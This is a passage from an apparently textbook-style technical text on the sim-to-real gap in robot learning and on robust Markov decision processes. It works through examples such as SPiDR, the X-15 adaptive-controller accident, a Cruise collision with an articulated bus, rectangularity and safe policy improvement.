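The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on the physical system. Engineers can usually run a robot's policy both in a simulator and on the real machine, which a hospital can't do with a sepsis policy. Robotics therefore offers some of the most direct measurements of how much model mismatch reduces performance.

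### Why robots learn in simulation

A walking policy that learns by trial and error falls many times before it walks. In simulation the falls do no damage, and one computer can simulate thousands of robots at once. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study of safe transfer from simulators to robots, completed 200 million training steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. At 50 decisions a second, one real robot would have to run continuously for 46 days to match this.

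*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys what simulators get wrong. Contact is a major weakness. Real materials deform, and a foot can stick, slip or lift off, but most simulators reduce this to a few contact points and a simple friction formula. They also tend to assume that a motor delivers the commanded force at once, whereas real motors lag, gears have play, and the available force drops as the battery's voltage falls. Mass and friction are hard to measure precisely, and wear and temperature change the machine over time.

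Small omissions from a simulator can matter. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies for a small humanoid were brittle on the real robot when trained without simulated play in the joints. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes failed transfers mainly to motor behaviour and communication delays.

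Training also favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors, for the same reason that an optimiser favours overestimated options. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. When they removed the limits on joint forces, speeds and posture, the policy crossed rough simulated ground by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. It broke its most-violated limit in 53 per cent of steps, compared with 0.5 per cent for a policy trained with the limits.

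Aljalbout and colleagues separate the *reality gap*, the mismatch between the simulator and the real world, from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's value in simulation and in reality. A large reality gap does no harm if the policy is robust to the mismatch. The performance gap can also be small when the policy is bad, since a robot that never moves does equally badly in simulation and in reality.

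### How a delay makes a robot fall

Suppose a robot's weight sits about 40 centimetres above the ground. Let x measure how far it has tipped, in degrees, counting both its lean and the speed at which it is falling. Without correction, x grows by about 10 per cent every 20 milliseconds, which is one control step at 50 steps a second. The policy corrects for 60 per cent of the tipping it observes, but its observation is d steps old:

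$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.6\,x_{t-d}$$

With no delay, the robot's tilt x halves at every step, and a 1-degree tilt from a push almost disappears after five steps. With a delay of three steps, or 60 milliseconds, x reaches 1.3 degrees before the first correction takes effect. The policy then keeps correcting for a tilt that is already gone, so the robot swings 2.3 degrees the other way. The next swing reaches 4 degrees, a third of a second after the push. Each later swing is about three-quarters larger than the one before, until the robot falls.

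Correcting for only 30 per cent of the tipping would keep the robot upright despite the delay, although without a delay it would recover more slowly than with a stronger correction. Training in a simulator without delay does not favour the weaker correction. Once the delay reaches ten steps, no fixed percentage works.

On a real robot, the total delay includes the time needed to sense, estimate the robot's state, run the policy, send the command and move the motor, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). *Booster Gym* (2025) measured 9 to 12 milliseconds between a command and the first movement of the joint on one humanoid. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) measured a delay of more than 50 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper 2, a cheap four-legged robot.

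How much a delay harms performance depends on the task. In *Homeward* (2026), the success rates of robot-arm policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on observations a quarter of a second old. When the arm instead held still for a quarter of a second before each batch of movements, success under the paper's own correction method changed by less than 4 points. Arms can often pause like this while the computer finishes its calculations, which a robot that is tipping over cannot do.

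### Measuring, randomising and adapting

The most direct remedy is to measure the machine and correct the simulator, which engineers call *system identification*. They send the robot a known command, record its response, and adjust the simulator's parameters until the simulated response matches the recording. If no parameter values fit, they can train a neural network to predict the remaining difference and add its output to the simulator.

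Adjusting a simulator's parameters assumes that its equations have the right form. A learned correction relaxes that assumption but is reliable only for motions like those in the recordings used to train it. Both methods assume that the machine has not changed since the engineers measured it.

*Domain randomisation* trains one policy over many versions of the simulator. For each run, the software draws physical parameters such as friction, mass and delay from ranges the designer has chosen. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average value:

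$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\left[\,J_{\xi}(\pi)\,\right]$$

Here ξ is one set of parameters, μ is the distribution they come from, and J is the policy's value under those parameters. *Booster Gym* drew delays between 0 and 20 milliseconds, which covers the measured delays of 9 to 12 milliseconds. The ranges can be simple because a few numbers describe much of a robot's physics. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, give joint friction, motor strength and link masses as examples for a robotic arm.

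Domain randomisation relies on the assumptions that the real machine resembles some of the sampled versions and that performing well on average across them is enough. A car that stops in time on nine out of ten simulated surfaces performs well on average, but it crashes every time if the real track is like the tenth.

Wider parameter ranges don't always help. In experiments by As and colleagues, widening the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not stop the resulting policies from breaking the safety limit in the test environment, which contained effects that the training simulator lacked.

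Chen and colleagues, whose RobustRLlib benchmark compares robust methods, also list adaptation during operation as an approach. The adaptive autopilots of the 1950s were based on the same idea. A neural network with memory can adjust its actions to recent observations without explicitly estimating any parameter. Weddington and colleagues combined such a network with a model of the average motor delay, and their robot's gait withstood an extra 320 milliseconds of delay. The network had learned a self-sustaining rhythm, so, unlike the balancing policy in the example, it didn't need a new observation for every step.

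Adaptation works only if recent observations show what has changed and the controller can adjust before the change does harm, without making the machine unstable.

### The same policy in simulation and on the robot

The gap between simulated and real performance can be small when engineers know the machine well. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) tested a policy that helps a robot arm follow a remote operator despite delays of 90 to 290 milliseconds. The average position error was 3.7 centimetres in simulation and 4.5 centimetres on the real arm, about 22 per cent higher. This result is close to a best case, because the simulator used the manufacturer's calibrated figures for the arm and the policy made only small corrections to a conventional controller.

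Kordos and colleagues found a more troubling result, because the ranking of two policies reversed. One policy had no incentive to save energy and learned a bounding gait, while the other paid a penalty for using power and learned to trot. They ran both on a real Go2 without further training:

| Test | Bounding policy | Trotting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty level reached in simulation | 3.7 | 3.1 |
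| Real robot, flat ground | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Real robot, up a ramp and over a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real robot, 10 cm and 20 cm platforms, then down a ramp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

An engineer who chose by simulated terrain score alone would have picked the policy that failed every run on the last course. Five runs is a small sample, but a difference as large as the one on that course would occur only about 5 per cent of the time if the policies were equally good.

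Kordos and colleagues think timing is the likely reason. The bounding robot spends about a quarter of its time with no foot on the ground, when it can do little to correct an error. They checked this by adding a 20-millisecond delay to the simulation. The error in the robot's speed rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second for the bounding policy, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for the trotting one. Adding a small, plausible error to the simulation therefore revealed a weakness that did not show up in the ordinary simulation.

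### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

As and colleagues designed SPiDR for tasks with a safety limit as well as a reward. Each step has a safety cost, for example for a collision, and the expected total cost, with later costs discounted, must stay within a budget. The method changes ordinary domain randomisation as follows:

1. It samples a version of the simulator and runs the policy in it.
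2. At every step, it also tries the same action from the same state in several other versions.
3. It computes the variance of the predicted next states, added up over all the state variables.
4. It multiplies this variance v by a constant λ and adds the result to the safety cost c.
5. It trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping the enlarged cost within the budget.

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

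If three simulators predict that a braking car will stop after 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, the variance is 0.01. If they predict 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 metres, the variance is 0.25, so the penalty is 25 times as large. The policy therefore learns to avoid actions whose outcome depends heavily on parameters nobody knows exactly. In the simulated tests, eight extra simulators were enough for the policy to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

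The team tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the policies trained with plain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move to hardware. With RAMU, another robust method, at its default settings, the Go1 followed commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed them all.

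SPiDR also includes a proof, similar to the simulation lemma, that the real safety cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between simulated and real next states. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy that stays within the safety budget in simulation also does so on the real machine.

It is hard to know whether the penalty is large enough. Disagreement between simulators measures their sensitivity to the parameters the designer varied. If every simulator omits the play in a joint, they can agree closely and all be wrong. The proof covers this case only by assuming that the real system is close to the randomised simulators, and λ must be large enough to cover an error that nobody can measure without real data. The guarantee also applies to expected cost, so an individual run can still exceed the budget. The hardware results are strong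 evidence for these two robots, but they don't establish that the assumptions hold for another.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its tail surfaces had almost no effect. A controller's *gain* is the size of its correction for a given error, and a gain that suits thin air is far too high for dense air. The third X-15 therefore carried a controller that set its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The controller needed no accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain controllers for flights out of the atmosphere.

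The method relied on the small oscillation to show when the gain was too high. Slack in the control linkages could hide the oscillation, so the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum as the aircraft returned to thicker air. Electrical noise could drive the gain too low. The tail surfaces couldn't turn faster than 26 degrees a second. When the controller commanded a faster rate, they lagged, and the delay could make the oscillation sustain itself, much as it did for the tipping robot.

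Computer studies and flights on another aircraft, which had less slack in its controls, hadn't exposed all these problems. Some first appeared when engineers connected the controller to a full-size mock-up of the X-15's controls. The engineers reduced the problems but didn't eliminate them.

On 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight, the aircraft broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams had no reliable control during that time. He reported warning lights, and ground controllers saw erratic data, but they kept telling him that the flight looked good.

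The X-15's nose drifted to the right. Adams, the pilot, took manual control of the small steering rockets, but the evidence suggests he misread an instrument with two display modes. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the automatic controller. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, then entered a spin.

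The aircraft came out of the spin upside down, in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. After another 17 seconds, it started to break up under the resulting loads.

On X-15 Flight 3-65, the adaptive controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft after it had come out of a spin, although the controller didn't start the accident. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it in time. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

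The case is a warning about adaptive control, though the controller was not a learned policy in the modern sense. A robust design that allowed only for uncertain aerodynamics would not have accounted for the arcing motor or the limit on how fast the tail surfaces could move. NASA didn't abandon adaptive control, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

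### The bus that Cruise's cars mispredicted

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. A flexible joint connected the bus's front and rear sections. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked its view of the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

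The prediction relied too much on an assumption about the part of the bus that the car couldn't see, and too little on the slowing part directly ahead. This was model error in a deployed system. The whole fleet of 300 units had the defect, which Cruise had introduced in a software update on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash.

Two days after the collision, Cruise updated the software on every affected vehicle. It determined that the error would not recur in the same situation, and it reported no other collisions from the defect. The crash was minor and injured nobody, according to Fortune (2023).

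A planner that treated sudden braking by the bus as possible would have slowed earlier, regardless of its prediction for the front section. The drawback would be a longer following distance or more frequent braking. Allowing for small errors in the bus's predicted speed, while still assuming it would keep moving, would not have been enough.

### When testing is a good substitute

There is a strong case that many robots don't need elaborate guarantees because, unlike a power grid or a patient, they can be tested with little risk. Engineers can run a robot slowly, hang it from a harness or fence it off, and fix whatever goes wrong. Failed runs of the bounding Go2 showed within a few trials which policy to reject. Ground testing might also have helped the X-15, since Barshi and colleagues blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment that arced.

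Slow tests can hide errors that matter at higher speeds. At 0.2 metres per second, a robot moves about a centimetre during a 60-millisecond delay, while a car at 15 metres per second moves 90 centimetres. A crash at twice the speed also releases four times the energy. Some machines can't operate slowly, because a bounding robot has to leave the ground and an aeroplane that flies too slowly stalls. Engineers can raise speed or altitude in stages, but each stage tests conditions that the previous one didn't.

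Barriers also change the conditions of a test. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that protective measures such as virtual walls alter a robot's behaviour, and that simulated people are usually much simpler than real ones. A fenced track keeps out the pedestrians and vehicles whose behaviour a car has to predict. Cruise could have staged its bus collision safely on a closed course, but only if someone had thought to have an articulated bus brake while its rear section hid its front from the car. Engineers can test such a case cheaply once they know about it, but finding unknown cases takes long experience on public roads, where a failure can injure someone.

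## Planning against the worst plausible model

Even when testing cannot find the harmful cases, a designer can account for them when computing the policy. The designer replaces the nominal model with an *uncertainty set*, a collection of models that are plausible given the data, and chooses the policy that has the best worst-case performance across the set. This decision problem is called a robust MDP.

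The idea goes back at least to 1973, when Satia and Lave studied MDPs whose transition probabilities were known only to lie in a given set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) objected that such work didn't explain how to construct the set. Most later research builds on its published version (Iyengar, 2005) and on *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). The two papers independently showed how to derive the set from data and how to find a robust policy with little more computation than an ordinary one requires.

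### The robust value

Let V with superscript π and subscript P be the value of policy π under model P, and let 𝒰 be the uncertainty set. The designer looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;V^{\pi}_{P}(s)$$

The inner minimum is the policy's *robust value*. Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst model for that policy. The opponent is only a way to find the worst case and does not imply that the world is hostile.

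Under an assumption explained below, the best robust value satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

Here 𝒰(s,a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions for state s and action a. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which extends the earlier formula for a fixed policy by choosing the best action in each state. The robust version uses the lowest average across the plausible distributions. Nilim and El Ghaoui also proved that the result is the same if the opponent has to commit to a model before the designer picks a policy.

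### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. The result is the true worst case only if all those distributions can occur together in one plausible model. *Rectangularity* is the assumption that they can. Suppose a battery loses 5 to 15 per cent of its energy at half charge, and 5 to 15 per cent when nearly full. If every combination of the two losses is plausible, the combinations fill a square on a graph. If the losses are always equal, only the diagonal of the square is plausible, and the set isn't rectangular.

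Iyengar gives an example in which the assumption is wrong. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 however many balls are blue. A rectangular set allows a different urn at each of these two steps. In the first step, the worst urn has no blue balls, so the chance of "not green" is 1/3. In the second, the worst urn has 60 blue balls, so the chance that a ball is red, given that it isn't green, is again 1/3. The robust value of the bet is therefore 1/9, although every possible urn gives 1/3.

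A designer can always replace a coupled set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The resulting robust value is still a valid lower bound, but it may be much too low.

Rectangularity also lets the opponent choose a new distribution each time the system returns to a state. Iyengar proved that if the policy depends only on the current state, an opponent with this freedom does no more damage than one who must choose once. The robust value is therefore no more pessimistic than it would be if the probabilities were unknown but fixed, and it also holds for a system whose probabilities change over time, as long as they stay in the set.

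### Why the problem is hard without it

Without rectangularity, even computing the robust value of a fixed policy is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of robust MDPs, prove hardness by encoding the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a list of unknowns satisfies every one of a set of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

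In a version of the argument for a fixed policy, a process picks one of the conditions at random and checks its three parts in turn. At each check, it stops without reward with a probability equal to the part's truth value, which is 1 for true, 0 for false, and possibly something in between. If it gets through all three checks, it earns a reward of 1. The opponent sets the unknowns to minimize the expected reward, and can bring it to zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition. An algorithm that quickly found the worst case would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

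The problem is hard because x must have the same value in every condition that mentions it. With a rectangular set, the opponent could make x true in one condition and false in another, so it could satisfy each condition separately and the computation would be trivial.

Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that even with only two candidate models, it is NP-hard to find the best policy that picks one definite action for each state and time step. If the policy may choose actions at random, the problem has local optima that aren't the best solution, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck. Without rectangularity, the best policy may also have to remember the past, since observing a transition in one state can provide information about the probabilities in another.

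### Coupling the actions within a state

The form of rectangularity used so far, called *(s,a)-rectangularity*, treats every state-action pair separately. A weaker form, *s-rectangularity*, keeps the states separate but allows links between the actions available in one state. Ou and Bi explain that, in the game, an (s,a)-rectangular opponent sees the action before choosing the probabilities, while an s-rectangular opponent must choose before seeing it.

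A three-state problem from Grand-Clément's lecture notes illustrates the difference. From the start, action 1 leads to a good state with unknown probability p and otherwise to a bad one, while action 2 leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. If the uncertainty set treats the actions separately, each could lead to the bad state every time, so no policy has any guaranteed reward. If the set keeps the link between them, a controller that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. Always choosing the same action guarantees nothing, so the best worst-case policy has to be random.

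*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets that give each state an error budget shared by all its actions. The opponent can't make the worst possible error for every action at once, which usually makes the policy less cautious. But the policy may be random, which can be hard to justify in practice. Grand-Clément points out that randomising a medical treatment would be difficult to explain to practitioners.

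A more general shortcut is unlikely. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that these two forms are the only ones for which a Bellman-type equation works whatever the rewards are. Some coupled sets also work if rewards don't depend on the next state, but evaluating a policy on such a set gives the same answer as evaluating it on a suitable rectangular set. Designers who need the coupling to affect the result have to use approximations or methods tailored to their problem.

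### One step of robust value iteration

*Robust value iteration* starts with a guess for every state's value and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman equation. With an L1 set, which contains all distributions within an L1 distance e of the estimate, finding the minimum is simple:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current values.
2. Take probability e/2 away from the best next state. If it has less than that, take the rest from the second best, and so on.
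3. Give all of this probability to the worst next state.
4. Average the values with the new probabilities, discount the average, and add the reward.
5. Do this for every action, and keep the highest result as the state's new value.

The amount is e/2 because, as noted earlier, an L1 error of e puts at most that much probability in the wrong place.

Take the earlier estimates for five next states and suppose that the next states' current values are as follows. With 50 records, the L1 bound gives a radius of about 0.5 for a single pair, so the opponent can move 0.25:

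| Value of next state | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Worst plausible probability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The average value of the next state is 84 under the estimated model and 59 under the worst plausible model. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the action's value is 84.2 in the ordinary calculation and 59.4 in the robust one.

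Suppose a second action has the same reward and leads to the same states, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 estimated from 5,000 records. Its estimated average is only 80, but the opponent can move only about 0.025 of the probability, so the worst average is 77.5. The ordinary planner scores the first action at 84.2 and the second at 80.2, so it chooses the first. The robust planner scores them at 59.4 and 77.7, so it chooses the second. The robust calculation therefore counters the optimiser's tendency to pick poorly tested actions.

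Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most about 460 sweeps. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact method for the minimisation in each step, with a running time nearly proportional to the number of next states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) proves that a related method, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy, finds the exact solution for L1 sets in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

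The L1 set lets the opponent move probability to the worst state anywhere in the model, even one the system can't physically reach in a single step. A designer who knows which transitions are impossible should exclude them. With infinitely many states, a planner may not know which state is worst. Shazman and colleagues use a method that plans only from the current state, by sampling from a learned simulator. They assume that there is a failure state worth zero from which the system never recovers, so the opponent can move probability there.

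### What the robust value guarantees

If the uncertainty set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the true value of every policy, from every starting state, is no lower than its robust value:

$$\Pr\Big( V^{\pi}_{\text{true}}(s) \,\ge\, \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P}(s)\ \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and } s \Big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

If the true model is in the set, it can't give a lower value than the minimum, because the minimum is taken over every model in the set.

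Because the guarantee holds for all policies at once, the designer can search through millions of them and pick the one with the highest robust value without weakening the guarantee. The same search would bias an ordinary estimate of the chosen policy's value upward, an effect called the optimiser's curse.

The probability in the guarantee refers to the data. If many designers each collected their own data and built their sets this way, at least a share 1 − δ of the sets would contain the true model. The guaranteed value is an expected total, so a single run can go much worse. The bound also doesn't imply that the policy is good. For an action that nobody has tried, a valid set contains every possible distribution, so the guarantee holds but may be useless.

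The set also has to cover all the state-action pairs at once. Iyengar builds a 95 per cent confidence region for each pair separately. In one of the paper's test problems, with 100 states and one uncertain distribution for each, the chance that all 100 regions contain the true distributions would be about 0.6 per cent if the errors were independent. The robust value could still be a lower bound, since errors in different states may offset each other, but the theorem no longer guarantees this with 95 per cent confidence.

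Four common problems void the guarantee:

- The model has the wrong form. If a battery's losses rise with power and every model in the set assumes a constant loss, then the true battery isn't in the set.
- A variable is missing. In the earlier drug example, where the record left out severity, a set built from thousands of patients would make withholding the drug look safer than it is, even in the worst case.
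- The system drifts out of the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui derive their sets on the assumption that the probabilities stay fixed, so records from a new battery say little about how far an old one may have moved.
- Somebody guessed the size of the set. Shazman and colleagues allow the radius to come from confidence intervals or from knowledge of the application. A guessed radius still gives the worst value over the chosen models, but nobody can say how likely the true model is to be among them.

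If the assumed model has the wrong form or omits a variable, more data can make planning less robust, because the set of plausible models shrinks around the wrong model and may exclude the true dynamics, which the larger set included only by luck.

### Action B after 100 clean trials

In the earlier two-action example, A always yields a reward of 10, while B yields 12 when it works and -1,000 when it fails. Certainty equivalence selected B after 100 trials without a failure.

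By the rule of three, the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, which gives B a worst plausible value of 0.97 × 12 − 0.03 × 1,000, or about −18. With two outcomes, 100 trials and δ = 0.05, the general L1 bound has a radius of 0.27. The opponent can shift half that much probability to failure, which gives a failure rate of 13.6 per cent and lowers B's value to about −125. Both planners choose A, the better action.

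If B is in fact safe, the L1 planner needs about 470,000 clean trials to switch to it, rather than 1,500, because its bound must hold for any pattern of outcomes and does not take into account that no failure has occurred. Both sets provide the same 95 per cent confidence, so the L1 planner's extra caution adds no assurance here.

### Choosing the shape of the set

Designers measure the distance between a candidate distribution p and the estimate q in several ways. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, and it depends on their order. *Chi-squared* distance squares each difference and divides the result by the estimated probability. *Wasserstein* distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

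The choice can reverse the decision about B. The KL and chi-squared figures below use the standard large-sample formula to set a 95 per cent limit:

| Set | Condition on candidate p | Worst value of B after 100 clean trials | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\sum \lvert p-q\rvert \le e$ | −125 | A |
| KL, estimate first | $\sum q\ln(q/p) \le t$ | −7 | A |
| KL, candidate first | $\sum p\ln(p/q) \le t$ | 12 | B |
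| Chi-squared | $\sum (p-q)^2/q \le t$ | 12 | B |
| Wasserstein | average distance moved ≤ ρ | depends on the distance to failure | either |

Two of the sets give no protection against a failure that hasn't happened yet. The estimated failure probability is zero, and both conditions divide by it, so any candidate with a positive failure probability is infinitely far from the estimate. The opponent can't choose such a candidate, however large the designer makes t. Iyengar proposes both sets and centres them on the observed frequencies. Using them is reasonable when every important outcome appears often in the data but dangerous when rare outcomes matter most.

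One of Nilim and El Ghaoui's sets is the version with the estimate first, which contains every model under which the observed record isn't too improbable. Keeping every model that gives 100 clean trials at least a 5 per cent chance produces the rule of three again. The large-sample formula sets the cutoff at about 15 per cent instead, which limits the failure rate to 1.9 per cent. An action that fails slightly more often than that has nearly a 15 per cent chance of passing all 100 trials, so the formula gives less than the intended 95 per cent confidence. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a version that adds prior counts to the observed ones. Centring a set on these adjusted frequencies is a simple way to keep the probability of unseen failures above zero.

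When all the important outcomes do appear in the data, chi-squared sets are attractive because the result is easy to interpret. Unless the adjustment would make a probability negative, the worst average is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] - \sqrt{t\,\mathrm{Var}_q[V]}$$

so the planner subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the next state's value. In the example with five next states and 50 records, this gives about 75, compared with 59 for the L1 set. Part of the difference arises because the chi-squared set gives no probability to the state worth zero, which never appeared.

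A limit chosen for one distance doesn't give the same protection under another. The chi-squared set lies inside the KL set with the same limit t, so it contains fewer bad models and gives less protection. Iyengar calls it a "conservative" approximation to the KL set, but it is conservative only in the sense of being smaller. With five possible next states, a limit that gives the KL set 95 per cent confidence gives the chi-squared set only about 69 per cent. Iyengar's L1 set errs in the safer direction because it contains the whole KL set.

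Wasserstein sets suit quantities such as charge, position or temperature, where some errors are larger than others. Suppose a model predicts that a battery will be at exactly 50 per cent charge. If the battery is always at 49 per cent, the L1 error is 2, the maximum possible, and it is also 2 if the battery is always empty. The Wasserstein error is one percentage point if the battery is at 49 per cent and 50 points if it is empty. The designer has to choose the distance between states, though, and that choice can determine the outcome. If a working relay and a tripped one count as far apart, a small Wasserstein set allows almost no chance of a trip.

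The designer can also simply list scenarios. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that with K candidate distributions per pair, the computation takes about K times as long as the ordinary one. This approach suits known faults that the designer can describe but has little data on, such as a plant that disconnects too early.

### Percentile optimisation

The robust value depends on the single worst model in the set. Delage and Mannor proposed a less extreme criterion in 2010, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe in their survey. The designer starts with a probability distribution over models, usually a prior updated with the data, and looks for the policy with the highest value y that holds for all but a fraction ε of the probability:

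$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(V^{\pi}_{P} \ge y\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

This is value at risk applied to uncertainty about the model. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that it becomes ordinary robust optimisation when the required confidence reaches 100 per cent.

For B after 100 clean trials, with a uniform prior and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed value is about −18, almost the same as under the rule of three. The values are close because, with only one unknown probability, ignoring the worst 5 per cent of models cuts the set at almost the same point.

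The two criteria differ when a policy depends on many unknowns. Suppose a plan uses the ten components from the earlier example, each with 300 clean trials, and fails if any of them fails. A rectangular set that covers all ten failure rates with 95 per cent confidence must allow each rate to be as high as about 1.8 per cent. The opponent can set all ten rates to their limits at once, so the worst chance of failure is 16 per cent. The percentile criterion gives a lower figure because it does not assume that all ten rates are at their limits together. With independent uniform priors, the chance of failure is below about 5 per cent in 95 per cent of the models.

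That advantage depends on the prior. If all ten components come from one supplier and share a defect, treating them as independent makes the 5 per cent figure too low. The rectangular calculation would be much less affected, because it already allows for all ten to be bad at once.

Percentile optimisation is also NP-hard in general. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report an approximation by Delage and Mannor whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(εN), where N is the number of records for the least-tried state-action pair. A hundredfold increase in N reduces the error tenfold, but the bound is meaningless if any pair has no records.

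### Doing no worse than the existing policy

Hospitals and grid companies already have operating policies, and often they mainly want assurance that a new one won't be worse. *Safe policy improvement* guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value is at least that of the existing one, sometimes minus a small stated tolerance.

The simplest method is to accept the new policy only if its robust value exceeds an upper confidence limit on the value of the existing policy. This test is valid but can reject clear improvements. Suppose the set contains two models. In a harsh winter, the existing policy is worth 40 and the new one 45. In a mild winter, they are worth 80 and 90. The new policy's robust value is 45, which is below the 80 that the existing policy might be worth, so the test rejects the new policy even though it is better in both winters.

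Comparing the two policies under the same model avoids this. The designer maximises the smallest improvement:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\big[\,V^{\pi}_{P}(s) - V^{\pi_b}_{P}(s)\,\big]$$

Here π_b is the existing policy. In the example, the smallest improvement is 5, so the designer can adopt the new policy. The maximum is never negative, because keeping π_b gives an improvement of exactly zero. The problem is harder to compute, though, because the opponent has to use one model for both policies, so the robust Bellman equation no longer finds the worst case state by state.

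An approach that needs less computation lets the new policy differ from the existing one only where the records contain enough examples of the new action, and copies the existing policy everywhere else. The diuretic policy described earlier, which left decisions to doctors in most states, followed a similar principle.

The promise is only as good as the existing policy. If operators already use A, 100 clean trials of B aren't enough to justify a switch, but if they already use B, the same trials don't justify a switch to A either. B might never fail, in which case A would be worse by 2, so a method that allows no loss keeps B. A planner that maximises the robust value would choose A whatever the operators did before. Safe policy improvement therefore suits an organisation whose current practice has a long and acceptable record, rather than one with only 100 clean trials, which could be luck.

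### Separate limits on harm

The criteria so far combine everything in one reward, so the designer has to put a price on each failure. Under *robust constraints*, the designer instead sets a limit d on expected harm, separate from the reward, and the policy has to respect it under every plausible model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} H^{\pi}_{P}(s) \le d$$

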